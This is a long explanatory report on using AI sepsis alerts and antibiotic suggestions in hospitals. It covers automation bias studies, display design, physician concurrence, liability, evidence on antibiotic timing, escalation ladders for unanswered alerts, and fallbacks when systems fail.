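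The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe ones because it includes cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion. The physicians would not have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion either.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians kept their original prescription in 54% of cases. When they changed it, they usually seem to have adapted the advice instead of copying it. Among the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, the final fluid dose still differed from the safe recommendation by an average of 171 ml an hour.

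Both papers measure the influence of advice as

(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose).

A physician who planned 100 ml an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and then prescribed 150 would have moved 50 ml of the 200 ml difference, for a score of 0.25. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe advice. A physician may therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still move part of the way towards it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these changes.

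The nurse in the simulation also argued up to three times with each physician for one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and let the dose go ahead.

The 83% is probably too optimistic for a night ward. The physicians had no time pressure and took about five minutes per patient. A third of the recommendations were dangerous, and the wrong doses were extreme. A reasonable-looking antibiotic for a patient who does not have sepsis would be much harder to recognise as a mistake.

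### What to show beside the suggestion

To review a suggestion independently, a physician needs to see the facts that could prove it wrong. The following display shows what the physician would see on opening the chart of the hypothetical 70-year-old man with low blood pressure. All values are invented.

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Blood pressure 88/50, 6 minutes ago; lactate 2.9 mmol/L, 5 hours ago |
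| Missing data | No white cell count since yesterday; nobody has confirmed his allergies during this stay |
| What changed | Score up from 0.38 to 0.81 in two hours, mostly after his blood pressure fell |
| Local PPV | On this ward, 9 of the last 24 patients with similar scores had sepsis |
| Evidence against | Haemoglobin down from 13.1 to 9.8 g/dL since yesterday, so check for bleeding |

The age of each input matters because a model can combine a new blood pressure reading with an old lactate result without flagging the difference in age. Missing data can be just as misleading. Some models fill a gap with a typical value, so a patient with no white cell count on record may get the same score as one whose count is normal.

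The PPV should be calculated from patients with similar scores. A figure for everyone above the threshold would be too low for a patient with a very high score and too high for one just above the threshold. The display should also give the number of patients, since 9 of 24 is a much less certain estimate than 90 of 240.

The evidence against sepsis cannot come from the model alone, because nobody trained it to look for bleeding or a request for comfort care. Clinicians can write a short list of such findings, and the software can search the record for them. It should show any it finds next to the suggestion. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians looked more at the AI screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they did not look more at the monitor or chart.

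All of this has to fit in one small part of the screen. The FDA recommends prioritizing the information most relevant to the decision and making further detail available separately. Nobody has shown in a trial that this five-line display prevents wrong orders, although there are strong reasons to include each line.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Many products also explain a score by listing the inputs that raised it most, or by highlighting part of an image. These explanations should help physicians notice when a model has relied on something irrelevant, but in experiments they have often made little difference. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the explanations plainly showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low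 bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

In the eye-tracking study, physicians looked at the explanations about as often when the advice was unsafe as when it was safe. The study included only 19 physicians, so it could have missed a real difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

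One likely reason is that these explanations describe the model rather than the patient. "Low blood pressure raised this score" is true whether the man has sepsis or is bleeding. The haemoglobin result helps the physician tell which.

Clinicians still ask for explanations. In the German antibiotic project described by Schmiegel and colleagues, explainability was a key factor in whether clinicians would accept such a system. But in both studies by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how they used them. A hospital that chooses a display by surveying its staff may therefore get one they like but that does not improve their decisions.

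Explanations have some value. With the standard model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw explanations and by 2.9 points when they did not. Explanations can also help the team testing a score find leakage before launch.

Showing physicians the advice's reliability looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

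The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. The light is also a second piece of AI advice, and a green light beside a wrong answer could worsen automation bias. A local PPV is a simpler warning of the same kind, but the trial did not test one.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* offers some indirect support for showing a model's performance. Its 121 participants detected about 60% of infections whether they saw performance figures, the inputs behind the prediction or similar cases. A hospital needs to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) anyway, so it should start by showing that figure.

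### Four ways to ask for agreement

A hospital can ask for concurrence in several ways. The times below are rough assumptions and exclude the bedside examination, which every form requires.

| Form of concurrence | Extra time | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One click | 2 seconds | A record that someone agreed | Looks the same with or without a review |
| Required reason | 10 seconds | A record of what the clinician found | People pick the first item on the list |
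| Own view before the advice | 15 seconds | A judgement that the advice has not yet influenced | The clinician may still change it too easily |
| Second reviewer | 10 minutes | Another person's knowledge | Delays treatment and takes a colleague from other patients |

None of the experiments described here compared these forms with one another, so the choice depends partly on judgement. For a first antibiotic prompted by a risk score, the best default seems to be for the physician to record her own view before seeing the suggestion. She receives a page to see the patient, with the latest measurements but not the suggested drug. After the examination, she selects "sepsis likely", "sepsis unlikely" or "unsure", and the EHR then shows the suggestion.

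Her view is not completely independent, because the page told her that something may be wrong. Recording it first does not remove the influence of advice either. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, every physician chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and they still changed it in almost half of the cases. But the record lets the hospital see when a suggestion changed a physician's mind, which it cannot learn from a click. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which physicians showed signs of overreliance when they received suggestions while still gathering information, which is another reason for caution about timing.

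If clinicians must give a reason only when they dismiss a suggestion, accepting takes one click and rejecting takes several, which encourages a tired physician to accept. The EHR should present the same question in both cases, preferably about a finding, because an answer like "new confusion, cold hands" describes the patient better than "clinically indicated".

Having a colleague review every suggestion would take too much time. At three suggestions a night, recording a view first would take 45 seconds, while second reviews would take 30 minutes of a colleague's time, plus any waiting time. Physicians can also decide when they need help. In the simulation, they wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 36% after safe advice and 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% compared with 28%).

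A reasonable compromise is to make a second opinion easy to get but require one only in a few situations, such as when the physician first recorded "sepsis unlikely" and then accepted the antibiotic, or when the suggested drug departs from the hospital's guideline. The second reviewer should hear the patient's findings before the software's suggestion, or both people may make the same mistake. A patient in shock may not be able to wait for a second opinion, so the hospital needs a separate rule for emergencies.

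### How to detect rubber-stamping

The easiest measure is the time from opening a suggestion to signing the order. Doctors in the 2023 vignette study took about 80 seconds per case at a computer, and those in the simulation took about five minutes with a mannequin, so a signature four seconds after the suggestion opened is worth reviewing. The interval alone proves little, because a physician who signs quickly may have examined the patient before opening the chart, and one who signs slowly may have left the screen open while answering the phone. The hospital should use these times to choose charts for review but never as a target, or physicians will learn to wait before they click.

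Simulated cases with deliberately wrong suggestions test judgement more directly. They should include correct suggestions too, or a physician could pass by rejecting everything. The results should report how many unsafe and how many safe recommendations physicians stopped, which were 83% and 29% in the simulation. These cases belong in a training system, because a false suggestion in a real patient's record could lead to the patient receiving a wrong dose.

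A hospital can learn little about one physician from a few test cases. A physician who rejects all five wrong suggestions in a test might still accept almost half of them in the long run. If 40 physicians each reject all five, the hospital can be fairly confident that the group accepts less than about 2% of wrong suggestions under test conditions. People are more careful when they know someone is watching, so the rate on the ward will probably be higher.

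Agreement rates for individual clinicians are also unreliable when the numbers are small. In the invented ward example, a physician who works four nights a month and gets three suggestions a night receives 12 a month. If she accepts 11, her usual acceptance rate could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. After a year, the figure is much more useful. If reviewers find that half of all suggestions deserved acceptance, a physician with typical patients who accepted 95 of 100 must have accepted at least 45 she should have rejected. A physician who rejects nearly everything needs the same attention.

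Chart review takes the most work but comes closest to answering the question. Reviewers take a random sample of accepted suggestions and look for signs of a decision, such as an examination note written before the signature, a dose changed for poor kidney function, or a second drug left out because of an allergy. They should not know the patient's outcome, because a death makes almost any decision look worse. They also need to review some patients who were not flagged but later had sepsis, to find errors of omission.

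None of these measures should lead directly to discipline. If a whole shift signs within seconds, the likely causes are workload or a badly designed screen, and punishing individuals would only lead them to hide the quick sign-offs.

### Is the physician there only to take the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that the physician's signature protects the hospital and the vendor more than the patient. The vendor built the model and the hospital chose the threshold, but the physician's name is on the order. She may have had two minutes to review a score she cannot inspect. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

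The objection is right about some hospitals. The physician in the invented ward example needs 90 minutes a night to review her alerts. A hospital that gives her only 30 has in effect decided that she will not review most of them properly, even if its policy requires her to. The experiments also support the objection, since trained physicians often follow wrong advice even when they are free to reject it.

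But the same research shows that physicians' judgement can protect patients. In the simulation, physicians would have stopped more than four out of five dangerous recommendations, while a machine giving the doses automatically would have stopped none. The better response is to give physicians enough time, information and authority to say no.

A hospital can check whether a physician has what she needs to make a real decision about AI suggestions. It can compare the number of suggestions with the time she has to review them, ask whether anyone has criticised a physician for rejecting one, and review how it responded the last time a physician accepted a mistaken one. If that investigation looked only at the person who signed, and ignored the threshold for showing suggestions, how they were displayed and the staffing that night, the critics' objection is fair for that hospital.

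### Liability for following or rejecting advice

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician gave less than reasonable care and that this caused harm. The details vary by state, and courts have decided few cases about AI advice. The usual rule compares the clinician's care with what a reasonably careful clinician would have done for that patient with the information available, so neither following nor ignoring the software's advice is a complete defence.

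Following an AI suggestion is easiest to defend when the treatment also agrees with accepted practice. If a physician examines a patient with clear signs of infection and gives the antibiotic in the hospital's guideline, a bad outcome alone does not make her negligent. She is more exposed to liability if she follows an unusual recommendation, such as a vasopressor dose far above normal practice, and cannot explain why it suited the patient. Signing an order for penicillin despite a recorded anaphylactic reaction to it would be very hard to defend, however high the system's score for the suggestion.

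Rejecting a correct sepsis alert can lead to a legal claim, and the log will show that the physician received the warning. Claims rarely follow when a physician rejects wrong advice, because the rejection causes no harm. Clinicians may therefore accept suggestions to protect themselves. Since most flagged patients do not have sepsis, a physician who accepted every alert would give many unnecessary antibiotics. A short note explaining the rejection, written at the time, such as "no fever, bleeding from the stomach, surgeon called", protects the physician better and helps the next clinician.

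The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it kept using a score after its tests showed that the score missed most cases. A vendor's liability for a faulty model is less certain, because US courts have not always treated software as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

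*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, recommends settling before a tool is deployed who is accountable for its failures. For a sepsis score, the hospital's lawyers should look for contract terms that make the hospital pay for the vendor's errors, and its insurer should confirm in writing that the policy covers clinicians who use the score as intended. Physicians should see the lawyers' findings and the insurer's confirmation before the first alert appears.

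## Acting fast enough in urgent cases

Every form of concurrence takes time, and a patient with septic shock may not have much. This is the best argument for letting software order the first antibiotic. A score can cross its threshold at 3 a.m. while the only physician is two floors away with another patient. If the software ordered the drug, the nurse could start it while the physician was on the way, and the physician could stop it on arrival. Supporters say that an hour's delay can kill, while one unnecessary dose seriously harms few people.

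NHS England, in *NHS aims to prevent one in four sepsis deaths*, says that the risk of death rises by up to 8% with every hour of delay. This could be a relative rise, which would take a 20% risk to 21.6%, or a rise of eight percentage points, which would take it to 28%. The research is much closer to a relative rise and shows the effect mainly in the sickest patients.

### What timing studies can and cannot show

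Researchers cannot ethically make patients in obvious septic shock wait for treatment, so nearly all the evidence on antibiotic timing comes from the records of patients whose clinicians had their own reasons for treating them earlier or later. Differences between these patients distort the comparison in both directions. Clinicians treat the sickest-looking patients first, which makes early antibiotics seem less useful than they are. They take longer over patients with confusing signs, who may do badly for other reasons, and this exaggerates the harm of delay. A department that is slow with antibiotics may also be slow with fluids, which could also exaggerate the harm of delay. Anyone who receives a first dose after five hours has survived those five hours, so delay can look safer than it is.

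One of the largest analyses, a conference abstract summarised in CiplaMed's *Optimizing Sepsis Time Zero Definitions Based on Associations of Time-to-Antibiotics with Mortality* (2025), included 640,117 patients with suspected infection and at least one sign of organ dysfunction. The researchers weighted patients statistically so that those treated early and late were similar on the recorded factors. Among patients with low blood pressure, the risk of death was 7% higher when antibiotics came after one to three hours than when they came within the first hour. Among those with a lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, it was 10% higher. For respiratory failure, abnormal clotting or a moderately raised lactate, the summary reports extra risk only for delays beyond three hours.

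A smaller European analysis supports more urgency. EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk* covers 872 adults with suspected sepsis in 23 emergency departments in France and Spain. According to ContagionLive's *“Golden Hour” to Start Antibiotic in Suspected Sepsis*, the odds of death rose by 6% with each hour of delay, and the researchers considered allowing three hours potentially harmful even in milder cases. The doubled risk and the 6% are hard to reconcile, because at 6% an hour the odds take about 12 hours to double. Either the first hour matters far more than later ones, or the patients treated after an hour also differed in other ways.

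Other studies find that the effect depends on the patient. Healio's *Patients with metastatic cancer, shock benefit from earlier sepsis antibiotics* (2024) reports that treatment within three hours had larger benefits for patients with metastatic cancer and patients with shock. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* found similar mortality with earlier and later antibiotics when sepsis was only possible and the risk of shock was low. At the hospital where the researchers developed their model, patients with probable sepsis did better when treated within an hour of triage, whatever their risk of shock.

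### The 2026 study of delay and NEWS2

A study in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* in August 2026 tested whether a simple score, NEWS2, can identify the patients who cannot wait. NEWS2 is the current version of NEWS, the bedside score behind the nurses' alerts at Duke, and staff can calculate it by hand. According to HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026), Chanu Rhee and colleagues examined 99,667 hospital encounters by 71,593 adults who came through the emergency departments of nine US hospitals and were treated for suspected infection. The researchers used a version of the score that also includes laboratory results.

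| Group | Encounters | Odds of death per hour of delay | Absolute risk per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shock, any score | 4,867 | 15% higher | +1.5 points |
| Score of 7 or more | 26,551 | 7% higher | +0.5 points |
| Score of 7 or more, no shock | About 22,900 | 5% higher | +0.4 points |
| Score below 7 | About 73,100 | No link found | No link found |

The third row is the most useful for a hospital. If staff hurried only for patients in shock, they would not hurry for a group almost five times as large for whom delay also seems to matter. For the roughly three-quarters of encounters with a lower score, the results support taking more time to find out what is wrong.

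These results do not show that everyone with a low score can safely wait. Physicians chose whom to treat quickly, and they may have recognised some of the dangerous cases despite a low score. A rule that delayed treatment for all these patients would remove that protection. By subtraction, about 1,200 of the low-scoring encounters involved shock, too few to affect the overall result much, so shock should override a low score. In *The Ability of NEWS2 to Detect Sepsis in Adult Patients*, a Swedish study of people with positive blood cultures, 9% of those who died within 28 days had a NEWS2 score below 5.

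### What the guidelines advise

The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) publishes with its European counterpart, are the main international advice on sepsis. They recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for possible septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, clinicians should investigate rapidly and give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, the guidelines suggest deferring antibiotics and watching the patient closely. The panel rated the certainty of evidence for all this timing advice as very low.

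In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses NEWS2 to determine how urgent a case of suspected sepsis is. Its current guideline, *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over*, dates from November 2025. The table combines the advice for acute hospitals in NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* with a flowchart, *Evaluating and managing risk of severe illness or death*.

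| NEWS2, with suspected infection | Who reviews the patient | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | A clinician trained in acute illness, urgently, with early referral to a senior decision maker | Within 1 hour of the score |
| 5 or 6 | A clinician trained in acute illness, within 1 hour | May wait up to 3 hours during investigation |
| 1 to 4 | A registered health practitioner, within 1 hour | May wait up to 6 hours |

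Signs of poor blood flow to the organs, such as a lactate above 2 mmol/L, move a patient from the middle row to the top one. If a single measurement contributes 3 points, the clinician has to judge whether the infection or something else, such as chronic lung disease, explains it.

Even the top row requires a suspected infection as well as a high score, and the reviewing clinician is supposed to consider other diagnoses. SCCM starts its time limit at recognition and NICE starts at the NEWS2 calculation, but a machine-learning alert may come before or after either. For its own audits, a hospital should count from whichever of the three came first, or a slow response to alerts will not show up in its figures.

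### The cost of unnecessary antibiotics

An unnecessary first dose is often the start of a longer course. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic de-escalation in sepsis patients is uncommon, US study finds* reports that physicians seldom narrow or stop broad antibiotics once treatment has begun. Suppose software gives a first dose to the 95 patients whom the invented score wrongly flagged, and 60 of them stay on the drug for three days at three doses a day. Those 60 receive 540 doses, although the software ordered only 95. The risk of kidney injury, gut infection and resistance comes mostly from these longer courses. Any rule that speeds up the first dose therefore needs a fixed time at which a physician decides whether to continue.

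Faster treatment does not have to mean more antibiotics. CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a study in which hospitals that had shortened the time to antibiotics for sepsis did not use more of them overall, and use fell even among the wider group of patients with signs of inflammation. But clinicians in these hospitals chose whom to treat, so the study is better evidence for having clinicians act faster than for automatic orders.

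### Where the minutes go

The following invented time budget covers a ward at night, from when a score crosses the threshold to the start of the first infusion. In the second column of figures, the software orders the antibiotic and nothing else changes. In the third, a physician still decides, but the hospital has improved the other steps.

| Step | Usual night | Software orders | Physician decides, other steps improved |
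|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician notices the page | 20 min | 0 | 5 min |
| Physician reaches the bedside | 15 min | 0 | 10 min |
| Physician examines the patient and decides | 8 min | 0 | 8 min |
| Physician writes and signs the order | 5 min | 0 | 1 min |
| Pharmacist checks the order before the dose | 20 min | 20 min | 0 |
| Nurse fetches the drug | 25 min | 25 min | 5 min |
| Nurse takes cultures, prepares the drug and starts the infusion | 15 min | 15 min | 6 min |
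| **Total** | **108 min** | **60 min** | **35 min** |

Removing the physician saves 48 minutes, while improving the other steps saves 73. The examination is the part that protects the patient from a wrong diagnosis, and it takes only eight of the original 108 minutes.

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that a hospital could do both. The infusion would then start after 11 minutes, so in the improved system the physician still costs 24 minutes. Rhee's estimates give a rough idea of what those minutes are worth, if delay really caused the extra deaths and the risk rose evenly through each hour:

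- In shock: 1.5 points × 24/60 = 0.6 points, or one death in about 170 patients
- Score of 7 or more, no shock: 0.4 points × 24/60 = 0.16 points, or one death in about 630 patients

Automatic treatment also gives the drug to flagged patients who do not have sepsis. The invented score flags 95 patients without sepsis for every 40 with it, so the benefit to each septic patient must exceed about 2.4 times (95 ÷ 40) the harm of each unnecessary dose. For patients in shock, automatic treatment would therefore do more good than harm only if fewer than one unnecessary dose in 400 caused death or equally serious harm. For those without shock, the limit is about one in 1,500. Fatal allergic reactions are much rarer than that, so the argument for automation is serious, at least in shock. But the harm also includes kidney injury, gut infections from antibiotic courses that nobody stopped, and delays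 in finding a bleed because an antibiotic is already running and everyone assumes sepsis. The timing studies do not measure these harms. A hospital can avoid most of the dilemma by shortening the 24 minutes.

### Saving time while a physician decides

**Standing orders for tests.** A nurse can take blood cultures and a lactate sample while the physician is on the way, if the hospital has approved a protocol that meets the federal conditions. SCCM advises taking cultures before antibiotics where possible, so taking them early helps avoid delaying the infusion. The nurse can also place the intravenous line. The protocol should limit the tests to one set per episode and forbid delaying treatment for a patient in shock because blood is difficult to draw. False alarms can still cause harm, because skin bacteria can contaminate a culture and lead to treatment for an infection the patient does not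 have.

A ready draft order saves a few minutes of searching and typing, but its contents need regular review. SCCM's 2026 guideline suggests leaving out antibiotic cover for anaerobic bacteria (which grow without oxygen) unless the patient has a specific risk, such as an infection in the abdomen. Piperacillin-tazobactam covers these bacteria, so a template that offers it to every flagged patient now conflicts with the main guideline. A better template has the clinician enter the suspected site of infection, then fills in the hospital's recommended drug for that site.

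A physician who is busy with another emergency can decide by telephone if a clinician at the bedside has examined the patient. The physician asks for the latest measurements, the likely source of infection, allergies and any sign of another diagnosis. The nurse enters the order and reads it back before giving anything. Federal rules require spoken orders to be infrequent. A dose can also be misheard, so signing the draft remotely is safer if the physician has secure access to the EHR. In either case, someone authorized to prescribe should still see the patient soon afterwards.

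**Drugs on the ward.** Stocking a few first-dose antibiotics in the ward's dispensing cabinet removes the trip to the pharmacy, which was the longest step in the invented budget. The hospital can set the cabinet to release one dose as soon as it receives a signed order, even if no pharmacist has approved it, instead of relying on the override. This also makes a second dose from another department less likely, provided both cabinets check the same record.

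In the United States, the emergency exception to advance review allows a pharmacist to review the order after the first dose. Until that review, the patient depends on the physician, the nurse and the software to catch an allergy, so the physician and nurse should confirm allergies aloud before the infusion starts. The pharmacist then reviews the order within, say, 30 minutes and in any case before the second dose. Poor kidney function usually matters more for later doses than for the first. Where a pharmacist joins the emergency call, as at MetroHealth, a quick check before the first dose may add almost no delay.

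Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore sped up sepsis treatment while leaving the decision to physicians. The Straits Times' *TTSH launches new initiative to tackle sepsis* reports that the hospital trained 1,763 nurses to recognise sepsis and bring cases to a suitable doctor. The median time from recognising a fever to giving antibiotics fell from 220 to 114 minutes, a reduction of 106 minutes, although the article gives it as 76. The share of patients treated within three hours rose from 37% to 75%. These figures compare the hospital only with its own past and do not show how many people without sepsis received antibiotics. Still, few hospitals could save 106 minutes just by removing the physician's decision.

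Sometimes care is delayed because an alert takes too long to reach a clinician. *Beyond the Alert* (Biesack, 2026) reports that Goshen Health, a community health system in Indiana, found that unit secretaries were the best people to receive sepsis alerts because they are always at their desks. The secretary takes the alert to a clinician who can confirm it, and a nurse then starts the recommended care. The article relies partly on a vendor's case study, so its reported improvements are weak evidence. The arrangement is still easy to copy during the day, but many wards have no secretary at night.

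### A score that calls the team itself

Software can also summon help without waiting for a physician. Nahass and colleagues studied this at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey and published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score for general decline that is recalculated every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the software notified the rapid response team directly but did not order any drugs.

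*RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system first tested how often the alerts appeared and whether they identified the right patients. It then set three levels, with red for scores of 60 or more, and chose to notify the response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's own physician.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the AI system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the system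 as activating the team automatically, but more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded activation, so the team evidently did not treat every notification as a full emergency call.

After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The Becker's Hospital Review headline *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* overstates the result, since the figure refers to odds and a comparison over time cannot prove the cause. Before adjustment, the odds were 24% lower, so part of that reduction came from differences between the patients in the two periods. Factors missing from the records could account for more of it.

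The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% reduction in the odds corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while activations rose by about 12 per 100. If the extra activations explained the whole benefit, the team would have prevented one death for roughly every four additional patients it saw, which seems implausibly high. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. The high-risk group may also have changed, because nurses who record vital signs more often will catch more brief peaks in the score, including in patients who soon recover.

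An earlier study at Stanford used the same score, but there a nurse and a physician responded by discussing the patient together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration (2024)* covered 9,938 patients and found a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of response team activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Stanford counted fewer team activations as success, whereas more activations were part of the treatment in New Jersey. A hospital that copies either system should decide in advance how to interpret a rise in activations.

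Neither study looked specifically at sepsis or reported time to antibiotics. They are mainly useful here as examples of automatic notification, which removes the wait for someone on the ward to notice an alert.

### An escalation ladder for unanswered alerts

An alert sent to only one person can fail because that person is in an operating theatre or their device has a flat battery. An escalation ladder passes the alert to someone else after a set time. The times below are proposals for a patient with a high sepsis score but no shock, and a hospital should test them in drills.

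| Time after alert | Who receives it | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Bedside nurse and covering physician | The nurse checks the patient and repeats the vital signs. The physician accepts the call or hands it over. |
| 5 min | Charge nurse, by telephone | Goes to the bedside and rings the physician directly |
| 10 min | Rapid response nurse | Examines the patient and starts tests under the standing order |
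| 15 min | Senior physician on call | Comes to the bedside, or decides by telephone with the response nurse there |
| 25 min | Attending physician responsible for the patient, and the nursing supervisor | The attending decides by telephone. The supervisor finds a physician to send and stays on the case until one accepts it. |

If the blood pressure is low or the nurse is worried, the nurse should call the response team and senior physician at once. The last person to contact is the nursing supervisor, who cannot prescribe but can keep calling until someone who can takes responsibility. The draft never becomes an order just because no one has responded.

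The hospital should assign each rung to a role on that night's rota and name the person filling it, so that an alert does not go to somebody on holiday. Tapping "accept" should pause the ladder for 15 minutes. If nobody has recorded a bedside review by then, the alert should resume at the next rung. If the physician examines the patient and decides against antibiotics, the nurse still needs a time for the next check. An earlier NICE guideline, *Over 16s (not pregnant or recently pregnant)*, set checks at every 30 minutes for patients at high risk.

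The five escalation levels can fail together, because one cardiac arrest can occupy the physician, the response nurse and the senior physician at once, and a paging fault can stop alerts from reaching anyone. If each person independently had a 20% chance of missing an alert, all five would miss about one alert in 3,000, but these shared causes make that more likely. At least one level should therefore use a different channel, such as an ordinary telephone, and at least one person should not belong to the cardiac arrest team.

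### When a first dose could be authorised in advance

By Rhee's estimates, if no physician can come for three hours, the wait adds 4.5 percentage points to the risk of death in shock, compared with 0.6 points for the 24-minute wait on the invented ward. A protocol could therefore be justified in a small rural hospital or on a long ambulance journey even if it would not be in a city hospital.

Guidelines already allow for giving antibiotics before a patient reaches hospital when the journey is long. SCCM suggests giving them in the ambulance or aircraft if a patient has probable or definite sepsis with low blood pressure and is more than an hour from medical evaluation in hospital. The service must first have a structured way to screen for sepsis, and SCCM rates the evidence as very low certainty. NICE says GPs in remote areas should have a way to give antibiotics to high-risk patients if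 transfer routinely takes over an hour. *Pre-Referral Antibiotics and Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis in Southeast Asia (2026)* found a lower risk of death among patients with septic shock in rural Thailand who received antibiotics before referral to a larger hospital. The study was observational, so patients treated early may have differed in other ways.

In all of these cases, a person has assessed the patient. A hospital protocol should keep that requirement, and use the software's score only to bring a trained nurse to the bedside. Such a protocol could be defensible if it met these conditions:

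- State law permits it, and the medical staff, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved it.
- The nurse suspects an infection and finds low blood pressure or a NEWS2 of 7 or more.
- The nurse has tried to reach a prescriber by telephone, and nobody can decide within a set time, such as 30 minutes.
- The nurse has checked for allergies, signs of bleeding and any request to limit treatment.
- The protocol covers one dose of a named drug, with an alternative for penicillin allergy and treatment for anaphylaxis ready at the bedside.
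- A prescriber reviews the patient as soon as possible and must sign a new order for any further dose.

Physicians should review every use of the protocol, including those for patients who turned out not to have sepsis, and check how often the nurse could not reach a prescriber. If that happens every week, the hospital should prioritize better night cover over a wider protocol.

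## Designing the fallback for network and software failure

If a sepsis alert never appears, the first dose can be delayed by hours, even in a hospital that has shortened every step between alert and dose. The score, the page and the draft order depend on several systems, often run by different companies, and any of them can fail while the others keep working. A fallback is the simpler tool or procedure that takes over when the normal one fails. To choose one, a hospital first has to know how each failure appears to ward staff.

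| What fails | What the clinician sees if nobody has planned for it |
|---|---|
| Data feed to the model | A normal-looking score that no longer changes |
| Model service | An old score, or a blank where the score used to be |
| Link to the cloud | The same, for every patient at once |
| Alert delivery | A high score in the chart, but no page |
| EHR | No charts and no electronic orders |
| Local network | No EHR on the ward, and often no internet telephones either |

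Staff notice within minutes when the whole EHR is down. A partial failure is more dangerous because the screen can look the same as it does when no patient is getting worse. The hypothetical 70-year-old man's score rose from 0.38 to 0.81 in two hours, mostly because his blood pressure fell. If the feed of vital signs had stopped at the start of those two hours, the screen would still show 0.38, below the threshold of 0.60, and nobody would receive a page. The model might recalculate every five minutes from the last blood pressure it received, so the score would have a current time stamp despite being based on old data.

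A missing score can mislead in the same way. A dashboard that sorts patients by risk may put blanks at the bottom, next to the healthiest patients. With HL7's CDS Hooks, the EHR shows no card if the outside service has no advice, and may also show none if the service doesn't respond.

Software can also fail this way when every connection works. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in drug alerts, some of which kept an alert from appearing when it should have. A 2016 analysis quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* concluded that such malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring do not catch them before they reach users.

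### Keeping an old score from looking current

Every score should be labeled with the time of its data, not the time of the calculation, and should expire when the data are too old. In the example, the screen would show "0.38, data from 00:10", then hide the number when it expires.

The hospital needs one time limit for the feed, which should never go long without sending data, and another for the age of the measurements. The second limit has to follow the nurses' schedule. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, a one-hour limit on blood pressure would hide the score for three-quarters of the day. A limit of the planned interval plus an hour would catch a missed round without hiding most scores.

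The same problem affects backup copies of the EHR. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide for hospitals, recommends a read-only copy that the hospital updates at least hourly. A score in that copy could be an hour old when the outage begins and would keep getting older, so hospitals should leave scores out of it. In *Resilience in Action*, a workshop for hospital informatics leaders, Jepsen, Dufek and Duffy say that any downtime tool must show clearly when it was last refreshed.

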